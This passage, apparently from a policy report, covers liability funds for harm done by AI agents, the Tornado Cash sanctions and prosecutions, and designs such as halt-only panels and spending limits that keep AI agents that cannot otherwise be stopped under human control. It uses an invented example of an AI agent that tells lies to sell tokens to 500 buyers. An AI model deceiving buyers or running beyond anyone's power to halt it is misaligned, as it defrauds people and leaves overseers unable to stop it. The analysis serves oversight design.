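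A bond doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement of who was to blame. The $50,000 bond considered earlier would cover a quarter of what the buyers are still owed after the freeze. A sensible amount is also easier to require when a freeze is likely to succeed. An agent that held only ether would need a bond 12 times as large to protect the same buyers in full.

Neither insurance nor a bond helps when the deployer ignored the requirement. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers with money from the motor insurance industry. Under the Directive, EU countries may use or create comparable schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable, or when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. These schemes should preferably not use public money, and no country is required to have one.

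A fund for victims of AI agents could collect a levy from deployers who register or insure their agents. If 100,000 agents each paid $10 a year, the $1 million would cover five shortfalls as large as this one. Honest deployers would be paying for dishonest ones, as insured drivers pay for uninsured ones. Herbosch defends spreading some of the cost of AI accidents across society when an AI system benefits people who don't pay for it, as safer cars do. That argument is much weaker for an agent that sells speculative tokens, and a fund that repaid every loss would encourage people to buy them carelessly. A fund limited to physical injury and the loss of ordinary savings would be easier to defend, but it might leave out the 500 buyers.

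After paying the buyers, a fund could also take over their claims and keep looking for the deployer, which individual victims can't do. A combined claim for $200,000 is worth pursuing for years, and the record of the agent's payments will still be on the blockchain if the deployer makes a mistake.

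## What happened when governments acted against software no one could switch off

Most of these liability rules are untested on irrevocable agents, but governments have already acted against a program that nobody could switch off. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixing service that contains no AI, and nobody has been able to change its core contracts since 2020. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, and Dutch and American prosecutors charged its developers.

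### How Tornado Cash gave up control

Tornado Cash breaks the public trail between two blockchain addresses by pooling money. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, along with a code derived from a secret. Later, whoever proves they know the secret can withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The service protects its users only if many other people use it. If 1,000 people have used the pool, the withdrawal could belong to any of them, but if only one person has, an observer can easily connect the two payments.

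As the appeals judge Don Willett recounts in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the developers uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and kept the power to update the pools. They gave up that power in 2020 through a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools.

The developers left some parts of Tornado Cash for people to run, and this mattered in each of the later cases. They created a token, TORN, whose holders could vote on new projects but not on changes to the pools. There was also a website, and later a changeable contract that kept a register of relayers. Relayers are outsiders who submit withdrawals for a fee, so the new address doesn't need ether of its own, which might reveal its owner. TORN holders who locked up their tokens could collect part of those fees.

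### The sanctions of August 2022

On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced sanctions against Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea. The later criminal cases involved $2.2 billion in the Netherlands and more than $1 billion in New York, so the $7 billion may include a lot of lawful money.

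The order blocked any Tornado Cash property under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with the service, including by providing it with funds, goods or services. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, listed the website and a series of blockchain addresses in its official notice (OFAC 2022). Willett counts 37 smart contracts in this list, which OFAC replaced three months later with a list of 53 addresses. Users with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

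American sanctions had previously targeted countries, companies, groups and people. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this as the first time sanctions had covered a smart contract that holds users' money without anyone having custody of it.

### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly use of the Ethereum pools from January 2020 until the sanctions with use from then until December 2023.

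| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |

The number of new addresses using the service also dropped and stayed low, but some people kept depositing large sums. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about 47,057 ether, then worth $62.6 million, in the first eight weeks, an average of about $128,500 per address.

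*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. It gives Ethereum's earlier average as more than 3,800 deposits a week. That can't be the average for the whole period, because at that rate Ethereum would have reached the paper's total for deposits up to June 2025, about 201,750, in just over a year. The figure probably describes a busy stretch. A fall of about three quarters from the long-run average is the safer estimate.

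The two studies also differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues find that every Ethereum pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before. Cristodaro and colleagues find that the Ethereum pools together lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months. Both findings could be true, because the largest pool held most of the money and the studies use different starting points.

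Neither study shows how much of the fall the sanctions caused. Cristodaro and colleagues note that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison and couldn't see whether users had moved to other services.

### Who refused and who didn't

Most people reached Tornado Cash through its website, which went offline. Some exchanges blocked transactions involving its addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues also report that major wallets disabled access or showed warnings, and that some gateways to the blockchain refused to pass on requests. None of this changed the contracts, and users who knew how could still reach them with a command-line program.

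A transaction also has to get into a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, stopped processing them after the sanctions. Since Ethereum changed its procedure in September 2022, specialist companies called builders have assembled most blocks, and a randomly chosen validator, called the proposer, picks one. A builder can leave out any transaction, and a proposer can avoid builders who include transactions it wants to keep out.

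When a federal court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders responded to the legal risk by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then supplied more than half of the blocks that still contained them. Proposers changed much less. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that the two largest proposers, which together accounted for about 40% of all blocks, went on accepting Tornado Cash transactions. From August 2023, one company, Titan Builder, supplied nearly all of their blocks that contained these transactions.

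Large proposers accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions even though those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees than other blocks. The researchers conclude that these proposers valued resistance to censorship for its own sake.

Refusals therefore made the service harder to use but didn't close it. One willing company can undo the refusals of many others, as is also true of hosts that refuse unregistered agents. If Titan Builder had started refusing too, Tornado Cash users would have had to rely on a few remaining builders or on proposers who built their own blocks. FOCIL, the proposed change to Ethereum, is meant to reduce this dependence.

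### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the service to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The users lost in August 2023, but on 26 November 2024 a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Willett.

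The main sanctions law allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett read "property" in its ordinary sense, as something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, and the right to keep other people out is one of the most important parts of ownership. After the 2020 ceremony nobody could alter the pool contracts, withdraw them or stop anyone from using them, so nobody could own them. He added that the sanctions didn't even prevent the North Korean hackers from retrieving their money.

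The Treasury's definition of property also covers contracts and services, but Willett concluded that the pools were neither. He reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and nobody is on the other side of an unchangeable program. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to every passer-by, because a vending machine's owner can unplug it and Tornado Cash's developers couldn't shut off the pools. He defined a service as human effort, and the pools were a tool that did nothing until somebody sent them a deposit or a withdrawal request.

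The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett replied that the fees came from the changeable relayer register, and that the Treasury hadn't shown that any foreign national collected them. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the government can sanction, or whether it has an "interest" in the pools. He acknowledged the drawbacks of technology falling outside the 1977 sanctions law, and said that only Congress could fix them.

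The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and other appeals courts can disagree with it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash addresses from its list on 21 March 2025, and a month later the Texas court barred it from enforcing the original designation. Cristodaro and colleagues found no rebound in use on any of the three blockchains by 19 June, although 90 days after the removal is a short test.

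### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in Amsterdam within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It also confiscated €1.9 million in cryptocurrency and a Porsche, according to The Hacker News' *Dutch Court Sentences Tornado Cash Co-Founder to 5 Years in Prison* (2024).

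Pertsev argued that he had wanted to offer privacy, that users were responsible for what they did, and that the technology made it impossible to act against abuse. Mondaq's *If Craig David Made Court Cases…*, a legal commentary, explains why the court rejected these arguments. The judges held that the contracts worked as they did because of "conscious choices by the designers", so Pertsev couldn't claim to be a powerless outsider. Handing governance to token holders didn't help him either, since the three founders had kept 30% of the votes and the token holders couldn't change the pools anyway. Dutch law protects some intermediaries that only carry other people's communications, but the court held that the protection exists to support free expression and didn't cover Tornado Cash.

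Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, appealed his guilty verdict within two days (CoinDesk, *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict*, 2024). In February 2025 a court let him leave prison under electronic monitoring while he prepared the appeal.

American prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Semenov remained at large. Storm's trial in New York lasted four weeks, and in August 2025 the jury reached a verdict on one of three charges.

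| Charge against Storm | What prosecutors alleged | Result in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to launder money | He knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion | No verdict |
| Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business | He ran such a business without a licence | Guilty; up to five years in prison |
| Conspiracy to violate sanctions | He kept operating the service after August 2022 | No verdict |

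Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three charges. She heard both sides on 9 April 2026 without ruling. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that she asked whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. The prosecutor said it wasn't, but suggested that maintaining it could be.

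The two sides disagreed mostly about what Storm did after the pools became unchangeable. Prosecutors said he deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees, knowing that hackers under sanctions were using it. His lawyers replied that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. According to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, they also argued that convicting him would criminalise publishing decentralised software and violate the right to free speech.

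### What protection developers have

American developers of such software rely more on a policy than on a law. After the verdict, a Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime, and that the department would no longer approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates transactions between users. The department can withdraw this policy at any time, and the New York prosecutors were still pursuing Storm. Crypto Valley Journal counts 66 organisations that asked the government to drop his case.

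While the retrial request was pending, Congress was considering the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto markets. The dispute over developers' responsibility also divided the industry over this bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the Cardano blockchain, gave that dispute as his main reason for opposing it. The Treasury told Congress that people can lawfully use mixers to protect their privacy.

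People who run a mixer themselves can still be convicted. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes a September 2026 ruling in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog, because it found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

### How far the precedent carries over to agents

An irrevocable agent's code may be as unchangeable as the Tornado Cash pools, but the agent differs from them in ways relevant to Willett's reasoning.

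| | Tornado Cash pools | The agent in the invented fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone change the code? | No | No |
| Can anyone be kept out? | No, everyone can use them | Yes, only the agent's key can spend its money |
| Who pays to keep it running? | Each user pays for their own transactions | The agent, at $50 a day |
| Whose money is inside? | The users', who can withdraw it | The buyers' payments, which they can't withdraw |
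| When does it act? | When a user sends a request | Whenever its program decides to |
| Who profits? | Nobody, from the pools themselves | Possibly the deployer |

The agent's wallet looks much more like property than the pools do, because whoever holds its key can exclude everyone else. People also routinely own stablecoin and ether like that in the wallet. A government that wanted to block that money could accept Willett's reasoning and still argue that *Van Loon* covers only the code. But it would have to show that a foreign national had an interest in the money. A deployer abroad who received a share of the income would probably have one, but an ownerless agent may have nobody behind it. Sanctions law also wouldn't reach an entirely American fraud.

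An agent is easier to cut off than a smart contract because it depends on services it must pay for. Tornado Cash's pools have no bills, so they kept running despite a ban on providing them with services. The same ban on an agent would require its American host and model company to cut it off, and it would have to find suppliers elsewhere. But the Treasury would have to name a person or entity, and Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash qualified, even though it had token holders who voted.

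The agent is less like a tool than the pools were, because it invents a business and looks for customers instead of waiting for instructions. But if a service requires human effort, as Willett held, an agent that does a salesman's work may still not be providing one. A court might also find no contract between the agent and its buyers, since the agent isn't a legal person. These gaps come from one court's reading of an old statute, and Congress could close them.

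The criminal cases apply to agents differently because they concern people. The Dutch judges blamed Pertsev for what he designed and did not accept his lack of control as an excuse. Someone who seals an agent makes the same kind of choice. But Tornado Cash did what its developers built it to do, while the deployer who told an agent only to make money didn't choose the lies it told. The Dutch reasoning supports blaming that deployer for leaving out safeguards more clearly than it supports convicting them of fraud.

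The New York prosecutors relied on upkeep and fees. The deployer of an irrevocable agent might avoid that theory by abandoning the agent on the first day and taking no income. If courts accepted only that theory, deployers would have the incentive to give up control that Kolt warns about. Galeotti's policy has a similar effect because it favours software that is "truly" decentralised. A deployer whose agent kept sending them money would find it harder to avoid the prosecutors' theory or benefit from the policy.

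### The lesson each side draws

People who build irrevocable agents can point out that the contracts outlasted the US Treasury's sanctions, which a court found unlawful, and that anyone could still use them throughout. Critics can reply that use fell by about three quarters, that the project's token lost 60% of its market value within days, and that two of the three founders have been convicted.

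The effect of sanctions on an agent would depend on whether it needs users who would leave. A mixer needs many users, so each departure makes it less useful to the rest, and Cristodaro and colleagues liken what happened to a bank run. An honest trading agent with many depositors could suffer the same way, since cautious people would withdraw their money as soon as the agent appeared on a sanctions list. The fraudulent agent needs only a steady supply of buyers who don't check, and an agent that breaks into computers needs no customers.

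The fall in use also doesn't show whether the prosecutions deterred other developers. Prosecutors knew who Pertsev and Storm were and could reach them, and the only lesson an anonymous deployer takes from their cases might be to stay hidden.

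## Whether users' trust requires agents that can never be stopped

In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash gave up every power over its pools at once. Depositors needed protection from developers who might take their money, but they would still have had it if someone had kept only the power to close the pools to new deposits.

The deployer can write a narrow power like this into the agent's code before sealing it. For example, the program could check a smart contract before each action and do nothing while the contract is marked as paused. A panel would control the pause, but none of its members would have the agent's wallet key. Depositors could confirm through remote attestation that the panel can stop the agent but do nothing else. If stopping the agent took several members, it would still fit the definition of irrevocable, because no single party could stop it.

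### Who may act, what they may do and when

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts the emergency powers of blockchain services by how much each one affects, from a single account to a whole network, and by who can use it. That may be a few people with keys, a council with a defined mandate, or everyone entitled to vote. A court could also appoint someone to use the power.

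The holder might be able to halt the agent, freeze its money, replace its code or spend its money. The power to replace code is the easiest to underestimate, because a holder who can install new code immediately can install code that pays them. A promise that the holder can't spend the money offers little protection unless new code takes effect only after a public delay, perhaps 14 days, in which depositors can read it and withdraw.

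The same delay would make a halt useless. Suppose the 500 buyers in the invented fraud bought their tokens at a steady rate over ten days, paying the agent $60,000 a day. After four days, one of them proves the fraud to the panel. If the panel halted the agent and the token sale an hour later, only about two more people would lose money, and the remaining 298 would keep theirs. A halt delayed by 14 days would come after the sale had ended and save nobody. Advance notice would also let an agent that reads the news empty its wallet before the halt.

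The panel should still publish each halt and restart as it happens, so that a deployer with friends on the panel can't secretly restart the agent to get a convenient answer.

### What each arrangement keeps

The builders' four aims were proof that no human is interfering, protection from theft by insiders, persistence and resistance to censorship.

| Arrangement | Power that survives | Aims it still serves | Main weakness |
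|---|---|---|---|
| Control returns to the deployer on a set date, as with tee_hee_he after seven days | Everything, from that date | Proof, until the date | Nobody can repair the agent before the date, and the deployer can rob it afterwards |
| Several key-holders or a vote govern the key service | Refusing the agent its secrets; approving new code | Proof and protection from theft, if approvals are public and delayed; persistence | A majority can collude, and a refusal has no effect until the agent restarts |
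| The agent's credentials lapse unless someone renews them | Ending its authority by doing nothing | Proof; protection from theft | An honest agent loses its authority if the renewers lose their keys, while a business that doesn't check goes on serving a dishonest one |
| Spending limits | None, because the limits apply automatically | All four | They don't stop the agent from taking money in |
| A halt-only power | Stopping the agent | Proof; protection from theft; persistence, if the holders use it sparingly | The holders may be absent, or someone may coerce them |

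Of the ways to control an agent, spending limits reduce users' trust the least. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services that keep an agent's key in an enclave and check each payment before signing it. They can cap the amount, limit how often the agent pays and allow only approved recipients. But a thief who extracts the key escapes these checks. A smart contract that holds the money can enforce a limit even then. If the contract let $5,000 a day out of a $500,000 fund, a thief would need 100 days to empty it, which leaves plenty of time to halt the payments. The agent could still easily cover its running costs of $50 a day.

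### A panel of five

Suppose five people hold keys that can pause an agent. Any three together can halt it, but none can spend its money or change its code. Each person is reachable within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five are reachable in 32.8% of emergencies, exactly four in 41.0% and exactly three in 20.5%. The panel can therefore halt the agent within an hour in 94.2% of emergencies. It fails in about one in 17, compared with one in five for a single key-holder.

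Absences are often related, though. The members may live in the same time zone, attend the same conference or rely on the same messaging app. The next table assumes that something occasionally makes all five unreachable at once, but that each is still reachable 80% of the time overall.

| How often all five are absent together | Chance that at least three are reachable |
|---|---|
| Never | 94.2% |
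| 5% of the time | 92.1% |
| 10% of the time | 89.0% |
| 20% of the time | 80.0% |

In the last row, the members are all absent at the same times, so the panel is no more reliable than one person. Recruiting more people with the same habits wouldn't help much, because if everyone is away together 10% of the time, even a panel of 500 can't act in more than 90% of emergencies. Choosing members in different time zones would help more.

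The number of members who must agree also matters. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control through bribery, hacking or threats.

| Members needed to halt | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |

If the keys could spend money, three signatures would be a sensible minimum. For a halt, two might be better, since the panel can undo a wrongful halt but not a theft. The crypto lending service Liqwid required only one, according to Elem and Talmon. Its core team got a single-signature kill switch that could halt trading within 5 to 15 minutes, alongside a guardian group in which four members must agree.

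When credentials expire unless renewed, people's absence can stop an agent instead of leaving it running. If three of the same five people had to renew an honest agent's credential at a fixed moment each month, the agent would have a 51% chance of losing its authority by accident within a year. Giving them a week to renew it each month would make this much less likely.

The 80% is an assumption. Elem and Talmon's data cover how quickly people contained losses, but not how often key-holders were out of reach.

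### Emergency pauses in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts, and many of them have an emergency pause. Elem and Talmon collected 705 cases of losses from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power could in principle have helped in 601 of them, which together cost $9.60 billion. People used such a power in 130 of those 601 cases. Elem and Talmon verified the timing and outcome of 52 interventions.

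| Who acted | Cases | Usual time to contain the loss | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or similar process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success figure appears to be the share of the stolen money that was saved. The exchange Cetus, for example, scores 73%, and validators of its blockchain, Sui, froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen from it in May 2025. The high score for votes is no reason to put an emergency to a vote, because it comes from five cases, and in some of them someone faster froze the money before the vote. On Sui, the vote came after the freeze, and holders of 90.9% of the voting stake supported recovering the frozen funds.

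The trading service Balancer provides the best comparison between software people could pause and software they couldn't. On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in its pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later Balancer had frozen every newer pool it could pause. It couldn't pause the older ones because the time limit for pausing them had passed. Their designers had set that limit so that eventually no one would control the contracts.

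According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer's review put the theft at $121.1 million, of which rescuers protected or recovered 38%. The pauses account for only part of this, because outside security specialists also rescued funds. Elem and Talmon conclude that a pause should expire only once the code has passed set security tests, and that councils should have to seek regular renewal of their mandates.

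Some of the rescuers had powers that would worry an agent's depositors. The Balancer thief had taken tokens from StakeWise, a service with a seven-member emergency group in which its core team held one seat. The group destroyed $20.7 million of tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address the project controlled. The same power could take an honest customer's tokens. Afterwards the core team started a vote to give up that power.

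Narrower powers can fail to stop a theft. Sonic Labs, which runs another blockchain, froze the addresses of suspected attackers within two hours of the same theft. The freeze blocked ordinary transfers but not withdrawals that the attacker had approved by signature for a different address, and 78.5% of the money got out.

These cases are encouraging, but a DeFi team that pauses its service protects its own customers and reputation. A panel overseeing a fraudulent agent would have to protect strangers, perhaps against the wishes of the deployer who appointed it. A working pause would not have helped the 500 buyers if the panel had ignored their complaints.

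### Weighing speed against lost trust

A power to intervene may put people off even if nobody uses it. Elem and Talmon therefore compare designs by their expected cost:

Expected cost = cost of the power existing + chance of an emergency × (time to contain it × loss per hour + disruption from intervening)

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of starting a fraud like the invented one, which takes $2,500 an hour, and that halting it causes $1,000 of disruption. If a panel can halt the agent in an hour, the emergency part of the cost is 5% of $3,500, or $175 a year. If halting it requires a vote that takes five days, that part is 5% of $301,000, or $15,050 a year. The panel is the better choice unless it loses the agent at least $14,875 a year more in business than the vote would. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure the cost of lost trust with much confidence, so the formula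 is most useful for showing how large that cost would have to be to justify the vote.

### Captured votes, stolen keys and slow decisions

An attacker can take over a system governed by token votes by buying enough tokens. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens and passed a vote that handed over contracts holding $9.5 million. The votes were cheap because few people still used the blockchain, and an abandoned agent governed by its token holders could become just as cheap to capture. Operators then paused Neutron and the connected Cosmos Hub, which limited the loss to $1.8 million but stopped the Hub for everyone for about 24 hours.

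People have less reason to buy votes that can only halt an agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a "Judicial DAO", a blockchain organisation that would settle disputes involving autonomous agents. If its rulings could move money, someone might buy those too.

Splitting a key among many people doesn't make it safe either. On 21 November 2026, an attacker took about $4.86 million from the exchange Chainflip, apparently with a valid signature from a key split among 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in signing. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that the theft took under ten minutes, too fast for the stablecoin issuers to freeze the money, and that Chainflip hadn't explained how the attacker got the signature. A key that could only pause the exchange would not have let the attacker take any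 money. A panel that needs 30 minutes to act can't stop a ten-minute theft, but an automatic spending limit can.

Someone with a halt-only key could still demand payment to restart the agent. Depositors would be safer if they could withdraw their money during a halt, and if the halt ended automatically unless a court extended it. The halt would have to last long enough for a court to act. On 18 November, 20 days after the theft, Binance announced a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The order names the attackers only as unknown persons, so a court can act without a known defendant. A 14-day halt would have ended before the order arrived, even for a victim as large as Binance, so a month would be more realistic for the 500 buyers.

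Slow decisions do less harm once the money is safe. Arbitrum's Security Council moved the Binance hackers' ether within hours of the theft. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, token holders had until 4 December, five weeks later, to vote on returning it, and a court order could delay its return further. This suggests giving a small group the power to halt an agent and letting a slower body decide who gets the money.

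The small group also takes on legal risk. Binance offered to cover the Security Council's legal costs and liabilities, with no limit on amount or duration. One developer told Hu and colleagues that because his team controlled whether an agent kept running, "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." Five volunteers overseeing a small trading agent would have no company like Binance to cover them, so the deployer might have to buy them insurance or hire professionals.

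### What a panel can't give the builders

A panel that can stop an agent can also silence it, so it can't fully serve builders who want agents to resist censorship. Choosing members from five countries helps, because a government that can threaten only one of them can't force a halt. But it also makes it harder for a court to stop a fraud, because the court could give orders to only one member and the others would have to judge the evidence for themselves. Builders who trust no group to tell a banned newspaper from a fraud will reject any such panel.

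Builders who want to protect depositors from the deployer have much less reason to object to a panel, because it doesn't give the deployer the money.

The deployer in the invented fraud would have left the panel out, and the 500 buyers would not have noticed. A host or key service could refuse to run sealed code that can't be paused, and it could check the code without asking who the deployer was. But the agent could still use a host without this rule, or have a panel made up of the deployer's friends.
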